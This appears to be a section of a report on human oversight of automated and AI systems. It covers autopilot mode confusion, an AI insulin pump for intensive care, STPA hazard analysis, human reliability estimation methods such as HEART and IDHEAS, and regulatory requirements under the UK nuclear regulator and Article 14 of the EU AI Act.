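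Rushby's autopilot had only two variables. Its mode could be vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude, and capture could be on or off. The pilot could select any mode except levelling off, or press the capture button, and the aircraft could come near the chosen altitude or reach it. In the mental model, which was simpler still, the pilot expected the aircraft to level off once capture was on, and kept expecting it until the aircraft reached that altitude or the pilot pressed the capture button again.

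If E means that the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, C that capture is on and L that the autopilot is in levelling-off mode, the two machines agree when

E = (C or L).

The search found a sequence that breaks this rule in 0.24 seconds, and it matches what happened in the simulator:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
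| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot switches capture on | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | No | Yes |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the incident by hand and proposed that capture should stay on until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby put this repair into his model, the search found a new mismatch. A pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would switch capture off without expecting to. Rushby then changed the hold button to leave capture on, and the search found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would think they had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway.

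Rushby then made the capture button do nothing while the aircraft levels off. The search covered all seven reachable states and found no mismatch. This result is weaker than it looks, because his rule disabled the button in the pilot's mental model as well as in the autopilot, so the search never considered a pilot who presses the button without knowing it is disabled and believes the capture is off.

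Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is on. He added a light that showed the setting and had the pilot check it before every action. The search then found no mismatch between the pilot's memory and the actual setting after any of the pilot's actions, which is when Rushby thought the two needed to agree. But operators who mainly supervise may not act for a long time. If a pilot wrongly remembers that capture is on and does nothing, the aircraft will climb past the altitude where the pilot expects it to level off.

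The model also doesn't represent time, so it treats checking the light and pressing a button as a single step. The captain in the simulator turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read a display. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined this kind of search with a simulation that includes time.

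Rushby offered the method as a way to find surprises, not to prove that there are none. Nobody can inspect a pilot's mental model directly, so he wrote down a plausible one and suggested that analysts could take others from training material. The method cannot reveal that a pilot is too busy to look or has trouble recalling the right mental model. It covers more of the possible sequences than test pilots, who can fly only a small fraction of them, and he recommended using both.

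Analysts could also compare the mental model from one aircraft with the rules of another. A hospital that is replacing its pumps could do the same, if the manufacturers supplied the rules. It might then discover before the first shift that silencing an alarm stops the old pump but not the new one.

### How simple a display can be

The MD-88 autopilot showed that capture had switched off only by removing the letters ALT from a small window. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann used similar models to study what a display has to show. Rushby cites their *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (2000) on an autopilot in service whose pilots could not accurately predict what some of their actions would do.

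A display need not show every internal state, and operators can read a simpler one faster. Degani and Heymann also worked out when a display can omit a distinction without misleading operators. Two internal states can share one indication if the operator does not need to tell them apart for the task, and if every event that can follow takes both to states that can also share an indication.

The second condition matters because a display can be accurate at every moment and still leave the pilot unable to predict what a button will do. If the original autopilot had a single light that was on whenever the aircraft was going to level off, the light would correctly be on both during the climb with capture on and in levelling-off mode. But if the pilot selected vertical speed, the aircraft would still level off in the first case and would climb without limit in the second.

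After the repairs, pilots could use this light to predict the effect of every control except the capture button, which cancels the capture during the climb but does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. The designers would have to show that difference on the display or remove it from the autopilot.

### An insulin pump for intensive care

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes an autonomous insulin pump for intensive care. Unlike the autopilot, which followed rules that engineers had written, the pump has an AI component. The pump sets the infusion from a sliding scale, which assigns a dose to each range of blood sugar. Patients who respond poorly to insulin need a scale with higher doses, and the AI component decides when to change scale. A nurse loads the syringe, supervises the pump and takes over when necessary.

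In one of York's examples, the AI component scores a change of scale at 70% and no change at 30%. The pump makes the change and shows an "uncertainty marker" to alert the nurse. In another, the pump predicts that it will not be able to control the patient's blood sugar. It sounds an alarm, puts an alert on the electronic health record and prompts the nurse to take over. She can look up the reason, the pump's past doses and its forecast. The pump normally requires an electronic prescription, but the nurse can override this when a doctor has ordered insulin verbally.

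The most worrying example for a safety analyst is a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who now needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but this time it fails to detect the need. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the pump keeps blood sugar between 6 and 10 millimoles per litre, but this patient needs it between 6 and 8. A reading of 9 is too high for the patient but within the pump's range, so no alarm sounds.

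In York's account, the pump explains its decisions, and the nurse spots the discrepancy because her training covered how the pump can go wrong. This is an operator claim, and the example gives no evidence for it. The explanation may not help much either, because if the pump has missed the sepsis, its explanation will not mention sepsis, and the nurse has to notice the omission.

### From an unsafe action to a design requirement

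System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) gives analysts a way to trace such a failure back to the design. According to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), it has the same goal as any hazard analysis, which is to identify the scenarios that lead to harm. But traditional methods rest on reliability theory, while STPA rests on systems theory, so analysts who use it look for causes beyond broken parts. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 thesis, in the collection of the MIT research group PSAS, applies STPA to plans for semi-automatic high-speed trains in Japan to find unsafe outcomes in which no part has failed.

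Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages. For the pump, they could go like this:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that the patient dies or suffers injury. The hazards are that blood sugar stays above the range the patient needs, or falls below it. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that blood sugar must not stay above the range the patient needs.
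2. Draw the control structure. The pump controls the infusion and receives readings from a sensor. The nurse controls the pump and learns about it from the display, the alarms and the patient. The doctor orders a target range, which the nurse enters.
3. List the unsafe control actions. For every command, analysts consider what happens if the controller omits it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
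4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

One of the nurse's commands is to tighten the target range. It can be unsafe in each of these ways:

| What the nurse does | How it leads to a hazard |
|---|---|
| Leaves the range unchanged | The patient has sepsis, and blood sugar stays too high |
| Tightens the range needlessly | The patient's blood sugar may fall too low |
| Tightens the range too late | Blood sugar has already been too high for hours |
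| Keeps the range tight for too long | The sepsis has cleared, but the risk of low blood sugar continues |

Take the unsafe action in the first row: the nurse leaves the pump's target range unchanged when the patient has sepsis and needs tighter control. An analyst who stopped there could recommend little more than telling nurses to be careful. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to examine why an unsafe action can seem appropriate at the time, and demonstrated the extension on stall recovery, using scenarios from Air France 447. It separates the operator's beliefs about the system's state, about its behaviour and about the environment. Any of these false beliefs would make leaving the range alone seem right:

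- State: the nurse thinks a colleague has already entered the tighter range.
- Behaviour: she knows the range is still 6 to 10, but believes that the pump will tighten control by itself when a patient has sepsis.
- Environment: she does not know that the patient has sepsis, because the test result went only to the doctor.

Showing the current range on the display would correct the nurse's belief about the system's state but not her other two beliefs. Sending her the test result would correct her belief about the environment, but she might still do nothing if she expects the pump to adapt.

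Her belief about the pump's behaviour is the hardest to correct, because it comes from experience. The pump has managed septic patients well before. Training could tell her that it sometimes fails to, but a similar warning did not stop some of Victor's drivers from hitting an obstacle. The designers should therefore look for a requirement that protects the patient even if the nurse holds the false belief. A first attempt might be:

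*When a suspected or confirmed diagnosis of sepsis enters the patient's record, the pump shall display its target range and ask the nurse to confirm it.*

Software with ordinary written rules has to make the request, using the diagnosis in the record. If the request depended on the AI component, it would fail in the case it was meant for.

The requirement gives the nurse a new action, confirming the range, so the analysts have to go through the stages again. She could confirm the wrong range. If she believes that the pump adapts to sepsis, 6 to 10 will look to her like a harmless starting point, and she may press the button as automatically as drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel. A better version makes her find out what the patient needs:

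*Within one minute of such a diagnosis entering the record, the pump shall ask the nurse to enter the target range that the doctor has ordered since the diagnosis. If nobody has entered one after ten minutes, the pump shall alert the doctor.*

The times are invented, and a hospital would have to justify them by how quickly harm develops. It would also have to estimate how often nurses would still miss the error even with the request. The requirement does not help a patient whose sepsis nobody has diagnosed.

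*Engineering for humans*, France's MIT thesis on the extension, showed that analysts can also use it to compare how designs affect safety through the operator's behaviour. In the sepsis case, a pump that only explains its doses is safe if the nurse's beliefs are correct. A pump that asks for the doctor's range can be safe even if the nurse is wrong about how it behaves, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

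STPA can take little staff time. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the engineers may have benefited from hindsight, and the study examined the reliability of a computer service rather than the beliefs of an operator such as a nurse.

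### Prompts about people and machines

STPA leaves analysts to work out how an AI component's output could mislead someone. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) provides prompts to help them. Analysts first draw the person's and the machine's steps side by side and mark every point where one passes something to the other. They then apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure's causes and effects through the diagram.

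Some prompts concern human intent, specifically whether the person is using the output as the designer meant or whether it is a case of misuse, disuse or abuse. For example, a nurse who accepts a change of scale without understanding it is misusing the pump. Ignoring every uncertainty marker is disuse, and using the manual override to start insulin without a doctor's order would be abuse.

The others concern the machine's behaviour. Here they are applied to the moment when the pump shows the nurse a new scale:

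| Property | Question about the pump |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the scale acceptable, for septic patients as well as on average? |
| Bias | Do the wrong scales follow a pattern, such as too little insulin in sepsis? |
| Variability | Would the same readings always produce the same scale? |
| Stability | Could a tiny change in the readings switch the scale? |
| Uncertainty | How does the pump handle doubtful readings, and how does it report its own doubt? |
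| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually for patients unlike those in the training data? |

The question about stability can suggest a fix. If the pump moved to a higher scale whenever average blood sugar passed 10, it would keep switching scales for a patient whose average hovered around 10, and the nurse could not predict the next dose. The designers could reduce this switching by making the pump move up at 10.5 and back down only at 9.5. Larwood and colleagues mention this technique, called hysteresis, but note that it may not always be possible.

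Asking about uncertainty reveals a weakness in York's marker, which appears when the AI component's scores are close, such as 70% and 30%. In the sepsis case, the component might give the wrong scale a score of 99%, and no marker would appear. A nurse who had often seen the marker on doubtful changes could come to believe that a scale without one must be right. Analysts should add this to the STPA as another false belief about the system's behaviour.

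Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based the scenario on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. One failure they identify is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the AI or accept its recommendations without understanding them. They trace the failure to data at the edge of what the AI was built for, and to recommendations that change when the input changes slightly.

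The same failure can thus lead operators to react in opposite ways. If half of a hospital's nurses ignored the pump's advice and the other half always followed it, the average acceptance rate could look normal. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, and the hospital would need to do this for each nurse separately.

They also suggest warning the operator when the system nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but concede that these limits can be hard to detect. Adelard is more pessimistic and advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data. A developer who adopts such a warning should therefore not rely on it as the only protection against unusual patients.

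### Pathologies without symptoms

Adelard uses medical terms to describe how AI components go wrong. A pathology is an unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination or data drift, that can produce an error. Its cause is a problem in the algorithm, data or software that development or assurance failed to prevent. A symptom is something observable in the output or on the user interface. Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. For example, a classifier like the one that chooses the pump's scale can be consistently wrong because it relies on the wrong features, but it does not hallucinate.

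Applied to the pump, with a language model added to write its explanations, the scheme might give:

| Pathology | Possible cause | Symptom available to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale for some septic patients | Few such patients in the training data | None on the display, which shows a normal scale |
| Doses that fit patients less well over time | The hospital has changed how it feeds patients | More corrections over several months, hard to see in one shift |
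| Invented reason for a dose | The language model hallucinates | A reason that conflicts with the patient's chart, if she checks |

The last column is the most useful for a safety case. Where it is empty, as for sepsis, the developer cannot claim that the nurse will notice the error from the display, so something else has to alert her, such as the request for a new range or a scheduled blood sample. Where the symptom emerges only over months, someone who reviews many patients' records, rather than the bedside nurse, has to notice the error.

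Adelard recommends looking for pathologies in several models of the system, including its architecture, its control loops and the tasks that people perform. Analysts apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to each part, as engineers already do when they study chemical plants. "Less" might prompt them to ask when the pump would give less insulin than a patient needs. But nobody has established a broad set of guidewords for AI pathologies, and Adelard lists this as a subject for research. For now, analysts depend on what they already know about how AI fails. Larwood's six properties could serve as a provisional list.

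### Working without a full specification

Without a full specification of the AI component, developers cannot identify all its possible failures, as Adelard points out. The methods cope with this in different ways:

| Method | What analysts need | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal comparison | Rules for the machine's modes and a plausible mental model | Rare sequences of events that cause mode confusion | Wrong doses, distraction and lack of time |
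| STPA with operator beliefs | A diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions that seem reasonable to the operator | Circumstances nobody thought of |
| Prompts and pathologies | A list of exchanges and knowledge of how AI fails | Misleading outputs, and errors with no symptom | Failures not on the list |

Formal comparison seems the most affected, because it requires rules. But analysts can still apply it to the conventional software around the AI component. They allow for any dose at any time and check only the pump's modes. Suppose the pump sounds an alarm for the nurse to take over, and she silences it while she finishes with another patient. If silencing the alarm counts as acceptance, the pump will stop adjusting the dose, but the nurse will believe it is still in control until she presses a button to take over. Nobody will then be managing the patient's blood sugar. This check would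 find the sequence whatever doses the AI component had learned to give.

Rushby's model also permitted too much behaviour. It even allowed the aircraft to arrive at an altitude before coming near it. If such a model contains no mismatch, the real machine has none either, provided it never does anything the model rules out. But a model that allows any dose cannot test what the nurse expects about the doses themselves. It would allow doses that violate any expectation she had, so the analysts would not learn whether the real pump does the same.

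Analysts using STPA don't need a list of wrong doses, because they define the hazard by the patient's blood sugar, not the pump's output. The missing specification becomes a problem later, when they have to name the circumstances in which an action is unsafe. York's guidance names sepsis as one such circumstance. But steroid drugs also raise blood sugar, and a requirement triggered only by a sepsis diagnosis would not help a patient taking them.

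One remedy is to add a rule that responds to the outcome, whatever the cause. The pump could prompt staff to take a laboratory sample and review the target whenever blood sugar stayed above the range for three hours. This could catch problems that nobody had listed, including some cases with steroids. It would not catch the septic patient whose blood sugar is 9, because 9 lies within the pump's range. The hospital would also need the sepsis rule, and neither rule would catch other conditions that change the target without pushing blood sugar out of the ordinary range.

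The published demonstrations do not show how many hazards each method misses. Rushby started from a surprise that NASA had already recorded, France and Thomas from a famous accident, and Larwood and colleagues from an invented system. Rushby's evidence is the strongest, because his search also found a fault in Leveson and Palmer's repair that their manual analysis had not reported. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same new system, have each use a different method, and compare the hazards they list with what later goes wrong in service.

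Adelard wants developers to decide in advance when they will repeat the analysis. They should repeat part of it after retraining the pump. If only the dosing had changed, the results of the search through the pump's modes would still hold, because the search allowed for any dose. Analysts would have to answer the questions about accuracy and bias again, and revisit the nurse's beliefs about the pump's behaviour, since she would have formed them on the old version.

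## Estimating the chance that the operator will catch the error

Hazard analysis can show how a nurse might miss a wrong insulin dose, but not how often. Analysts try to estimate this with human reliability analysis. They break a job into tasks, work out how a person could fail at each, and estimate a human error probability, the share of opportunities on which the person would fail. If nurses missed 3 of every 100 wrong doses, the probability would be 3%. Engineers can use this figure alongside the failure rates of pumps and sensors.

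Few organisations have recorded enough operator errors to measure their probability directly, so analysts usually start from a published rate and adjust it by judgement. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report for the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found 72 potentially relevant tools and judged 17 potentially useful in major hazard industries. One of the oldest is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in which analysts split a task into small steps and look up an error rate for each. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985, is quicker because analysts start from the general type of task.

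### HEART and the wrong insulin rate

An analyst using HEART first chooses one of nine types of task, each with a basic error rate. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely from a list of 38. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst gives it a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly it applies. If B is the basic rate, Mᵢ the multiplier for condition i and wᵢ its weight, the human error probability is

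P = B × Π [(Mᵢ − 1) × wᵢ + 1],

where Π means that the analyst multiplies the brackets for all the chosen conditions. A condition with a weight of 0 changes nothing, while one with a weight of 1 has its full effect. If the result exceeds 1, the analyst treats it as 1.

Suppose the pump sets a wrong insulin rate without sounding an alarm, and the nurse has to notice it when she checks the display. The analyst might call this a routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill, which has a basic rate of 0.02. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, list the multipliers. The weights here are invented:

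| Condition | Multiplier | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is important but rare or new to the nurse | 17 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| She has too little time to detect and correct the error | 11 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Her model of the pump differs from the designer's | 8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The estimate is

0.02 × 2.6 × 2.0 × 2.4 ≈ 0.25,

so the nurse would miss one wrong rate in four. If the analyst halves all three weights, the estimate falls to 9%. If the analyst doubles them, it rises to 96%. An analyst would struggle to defend a weight of 0.1 against a colleague who preferred 0.2.

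The choice of task type can matter even more. With the original weights, the estimates would be:

| Type of task | Basic rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Completely familiar and well designed, with expert staff and time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.5% |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 4% |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid | 0.02 | 25% |
| Fairly simple, but done quickly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 100% |

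A nurse who glances at the pump between patients could fit either of the last two descriptions.

HEART also has a task type for people who respond to system commands with the help of an automated system that accurately interprets what is happening. Its basic rate is only 0.00002. This type does not suit this estimate, because the pump's developer needs to know what the nurse does when the pump is wrong. Choosing it would make the estimate a thousand times lower by assuming that the pump is right.

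The list of conditions is poorly suited to the supervision of AI in other ways. It has no condition for trusting a machine that is nearly always right. The closest condition is a mismatch between perceived and real risk, with a multiplier of 4. Prolonged inactivity has a multiplier of only 1.1 for the first half hour, but Bainbridge thought nobody could effectively monitor an uneventful display for much longer than that.

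Williams later updated the method with Bell in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016). They searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, revised the other six and added two conditions: distraction, with a multiplier of 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4. People are least reliable at around 3 a.m. If the nurse made the check at that hour, the chance of missing the wrong rate would rise from 25% to 60%.

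### Eight nurses apply the method

Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, asked eight experienced nurses in Bogotá to assess the task of giving a drug infusion in neonatal intensive care. The nurses chose the task type and weights themselves. The study compared labels that looked alike with labels redesigned to be easier to tell apart.

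With the old labels, the formula gave an error probability of 1.33, which the researchers capped at 1. Taken literally, this means that nurses would get every such infusion wrong. The redesigned labels reduced the probability to 0.51. The study used a basic rate of 0.002, but Aghaei and colleagues list 0.0004 for the same type of task, which would give about 0.27 with the old labels and 0.10 with the new ones. Some of the nurses had preferred to call the task complex because they rarely had time to correct mistakes. The basic rate for complex tasks in that list is 0.16.

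The basic rate cancels out when an analyst compares two designs. Before the cap, the new labels reduced the estimate by about 60% whichever rate the analyst used. HEART therefore seems more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how often people will fail. But the comparison still depends on judgement. The reduction was only about 43% when the researchers treated the labels as inconsistent displays instead of a mismatch between the nurse's and designer's models. The nurses also supplied the weights, so the study measured their opinion of the labels rather than the errors they made with them.

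### Detecting, understanding, deciding and acting

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a newer family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). According to *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, the NRC did so because analysts had begun to study situations that older methods did not cover.

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides an operator's work into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. For each of these, analysts identify how the operator could fail and what would make failure more likely, and software calculates the probability of failure. The method accounts separately for the chance that the operator runs out of time.

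Apart from teamwork, these are almost the same steps that an operator claim depends on. To take some invented figures, suppose the nurse has a 5% chance of running out of time. She also has a 10% chance of failing to detect the wrong rate, 20% of failing to understand it, 5% of making the wrong decision and 1% of carrying out the right one badly. If each figure assumes success in the earlier steps, her overall chance of failure is

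1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 36%.

A perfect alarm would remove the detection failures but still leave a 29% chance of failure, because the nurse would often not understand what was wrong. The designers could not learn this from HEART's single figure of 25%.

Analysts using IDHEAS still have to judge which influences apply and how they combine. HEART multiplies the effects of its conditions, which raises the nurse's basic error rate by a factor of about 12.5. If the analyst added the three increases instead, the factor would be 1 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 1.4 = 5, and the estimate would fall from 25% to 10%. The NRC has published data on the combined effects of several influences, and it paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA accounts for them.

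### What digital interfaces change

Engineers developed the older methods for control rooms with dials and switches. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a report by the consultancy Frazer-Nash for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), examines whether they work for computer screens. It describes a 2010 assessment in which three older methods, including THERP, gave error probabilities about ten times lower than published data on computer interfaces suggested. The data were sparse, and people seemed ten times more reliable at whole jobs, such as restarting a reactor, than at individual actions on a screen, possibly because they corrected many of their slips along the way.

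In a later experiment, 16 licensed nuclear operators answered 36 questions about a plant's condition using conventional panels and digital displays. The type of task affected their errors more than the type of display, which had no statistically significant effect. The operators were about 20% slower with the digital displays, even though they didn't have to switch pages. A nurse who has to open several menus to find the pump's past doses could lose more time.

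People make many errors when they are rushed. In another experiment that the ONR report describes, 60 people with engineering backgrounds followed computerised emergency procedures, with time limits ranging from 0.8 to 1.6 times the standard time for the job. They made fewer errors when they had more time, but average error rates were still between 10% and 60%. A developer who measures how long nurses usually take to correct a dose should therefore not assume that allowing that much time is enough.

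Frazer-Nash concluded that analysts should base error probabilities on the difficulty of the task and not on features of the screen, provided that the developer has first shown that the interface was designed to minimise errors. The digital displays in the experiment with licensed operators came from a laboratory with decades of design experience, so worse displays might well have caused more errors. In another study, a display organised around the plant's functions reduced false diagnoses by a factor of ten.

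### When the same patients are hard for both

Even a good estimate of the nurse's reliability can produce a badly wrong estimate of the risk to patients. The chance that the pump sets a wrong dose and the nurse misses it is

P(uncaught error) = P(AI wrong) × P(missed given AI wrong).

Analysts go wrong when they replace the last term with the nurse's average miss rate across all patients. The pump does not make its errors on average patients. To take some invented figures:

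| | Ordinary patients | Hard patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doses | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that the pump's dose is wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that the nurse would miss a wrong dose | 10% | 80% |

Overall, the pump gets 0.595% of doses wrong. The nurse's average miss rate, weighted by how many doses each group receives, is 13.5%. If the two were independent, the chance of an uncaught error would be

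0.00595 × 0.135 ≈ 0.0008,

or about 1 dose in 1,250. But the correct calculation treats the groups separately:

0.95 × 0.001 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 ≈ 0.0041,

or about 1 in 240. The risk is five times higher than the first calculation suggests, because the nurse misses 69% of the errors that the pump actually makes.

This happens even though the pump does not influence the nurse at all. Both simply do worse with the same patients. If a is the pump's error rate for a given patient and m the nurse's miss rate, then

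P(uncaught error) = mean(a) × mean(m) + Cov(a, m),

where the covariance, Cov(a, m), measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. It can also be negative. If the pump mostly failed with patients whom nurses find easy, they would catch more of its errors than their average suggests.

Wrongly assuming independence can also make a nearly useless remedy look effective. Suppose training reduces the nurse's miss rate for ordinary patients from 10% to 1% but does not help with hard ones. Her average miss rate falls by 63%, so an analyst who assumed independence would expect uncaught errors to fall by 63% too. They would fall by only about 2%, because nearly all of them involve hard patients.

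A simulator study in Norway shows how much an operator's success can depend on conditions. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 14 crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. All of them succeeded when the instruments worked. When the radiation indications for the fault also failed, 7 of the 14 did not succeed. An estimate based only on the first scenario would have greatly overstated the crews' reliability in the second.

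HEART has no way to model dependence, as Bell and Holroyd point out. THERP has one, although its designers meant it for one human error following another. The analyst judges the dependence to be zero, low, moderate, high or complete. If a person's usual error probability is P, the probability after an earlier failure is (1 + 19P)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate and (1 + P)/2 for high. For the nurse's average of 13.5%, these formulas give 18%, 26% and 57%. Her real miss rate is 69%, so even an analyst who assumed high dependence would underestimate the risk.

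Analysts can also overestimate dependence. In another of the Norwegian scenarios, some crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all of them started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used THERP's approach and were too pessimistic about whether crews that missed the first deadline would meet the second. New information can help people recover from an earlier mistake. For example, a nurse who overlooks a wrong dose may notice its effect on the patient's blood sugar an hour later.

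### Analysts' predictions against real crews

In a 1997 study, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested these methods by having 30 assessors estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks without knowing the true values. Ten used HEART, ten used THERP and ten used a third method. The estimates correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly outperformed the others. Bell and Holroyd call the accuracy reasonable but warn that two people using HEART can reach very different estimates for the same task.

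The Norwegian study was a harder test, because 13 teams of analysts had to predict how the crews would handle detailed emergencies. Their estimates for the same task varied greatly. Many teams ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, and some were too optimistic about the hardest ones. The teams had often paid too little attention to how crews would diagnose the problem, or had identified a difficulty without raising the estimated probability of error. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator cannot treat any method's estimate as a safe upper limit. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread between calculated and experimental results at close to "three digits", or nearly a thousandfold.

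In a follow-up study, the NRC had nine teams predict the performance of four crews at an American plant. These analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers, which the earlier teams could not. They still disagreed significantly, though less than in the Norwegian study, and their predictions seemed better overall. But teams that used the same method sometimes reached similar probabilities for different reasons. One team might expect a crew to misdiagnose the fault while another expected it to carry out the right response badly, so a plant could not tell from the probabilities alone which problem to fix.

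Neither study had enough crews to check the small probabilities that safety cases often need. The evidence that some estimates were too optimistic is strongest for difficult tasks, where several crews failed.

### Whether to give a number at all

Critics of numerical estimates can point out that HEART's estimate of the nurse's chance of failure ranged from 0.5% to 100%, depending on choices that competent analysts could reasonably make differently. Frazer-Nash doubted that any analyst could use judgement alone to turn the complexity of a computer interface into a sound error probability. Readers who never see the weights behind a figure such as 25% can also mistake it for a measurement. HSE advises that most industries need only a qualitative assessment of human error, although a quantitative one may suit some major hazards.

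A safety case that doesn't estimate the chance that the operator will catch the error still makes an assumption about it. If a hospital accepts the pump because "the nurse will intervene", it has assumed that she will do so often enough, without stating how often that is. Boeing made a similar assumption about 737 MAX pilots. Frazer-Nash acknowledged that the chance is difficult to estimate, but without a measure of the risk, developers and regulators must rely on opinion to judge whether a possible error is likely enough to justify changing the design.

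The reply is persuasive, but it does not make the estimates more accurate. One honest way to use them is to compare them with how reliable the operator would have to be. Suppose the hospital will accept at most one uncaught dangerous dose in 10,000, and the pump sets a dangerous dose once in 1,000. The nurse can then miss no more than 10% of the pump's errors. HEART's estimates ran from 9% to 96% as the weights changed, so only the most favourable one meets the limit, and the hospital should add a safeguard that does not depend on the nurse. If the pump set a dangerous dose only once in 3,000, the nurse could miss up to 30%. The estimates would then be too uncertain to show whether nurses meet that limit, and the hospital would need to test them in a simulator on the kinds of patients for whom the pump is most likely to be wrong.

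## What regulators require to be shown about the operator

A hospital that tested its nurses on the pump's most likely errors might be doing more than the law requires. Most rules on safety-critical systems require design features, such as a stop button, and documented processes. Some require tests with representative users, but very few set a measured result that operators must achieve, such as a minimum share who respond in time.

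### Nuclear plants: substantiating an action

*Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) for inspectors who assess safety cases, lists the conditions under which a plant may count a person as a safeguard. Operators must have enough time to act, enough information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures and assurance that staff follow them. ONR calls an action "substantiated" when evidence shows that it is feasible and sufficiently reliable.

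The four-line safety case for the pump would fail this test, because its training records meet only one of the conditions. An inspector could also ask how long nurses take to correct a dose compared with the time available, and what they would do if an alarm failed. ONR wants analysts to look for over-reliance on automatic protection, which can make people less likely to act when the safety case depends on it.

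The more important the operator's action, the stronger the evidence must be. ONR has more confidence in a walk through the real plant than in a discussion based on design drawings, and may expect highly realistic simulation for hazardous, unfamiliar work. It warns against relying on incident records alone, because people under-report failures.

ONR also expects a plant's analysts to limit the combined reliability they claim for several human actions in one accident sequence. Suppose three operators each have a 1% chance of failing. If their failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a million. But a heavy workload could affect all of them, so analysts might claim no better than, say, one in 10,000.

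ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023) describes the process that should produce this evidence. Specialists in human performance are involved from the start of the design, and do more work where safety relies heavily on people or the technology is new. If the project closes a problem without fully solving it, the safety case has to include the remaining shortfall. For example, if designers could not shorten the pump's menus, the analysts would have to add the extra seconds to the nurse's response time.

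ONR prescribes no particular method, so a lot depends on the inspector's judgement. A licensee could also substantiate its operators' response to every fault it had identified, and those operators could still miss an AI error that nobody had listed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 mostly requires design features. A high-risk AI system must let its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, override outputs, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's text allows the provider to build these measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

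A button that only stopped the insulin pump would not meet the requirement for a safe state, because cutting off insulin may endanger a patient whose blood sugar is already high.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since telling people that an AI made mistakes had little immediate effect in the experiment with cell images. A 2026 amendment to the Act's article on AI literacy requires organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital could therefore comply with both articles by explaining automation bias to every nurse, even if the nurses went on accepting wrong doses.

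*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. A system could pass the checklist even if its overseers miss wrong outputs or fail to override them correctly.

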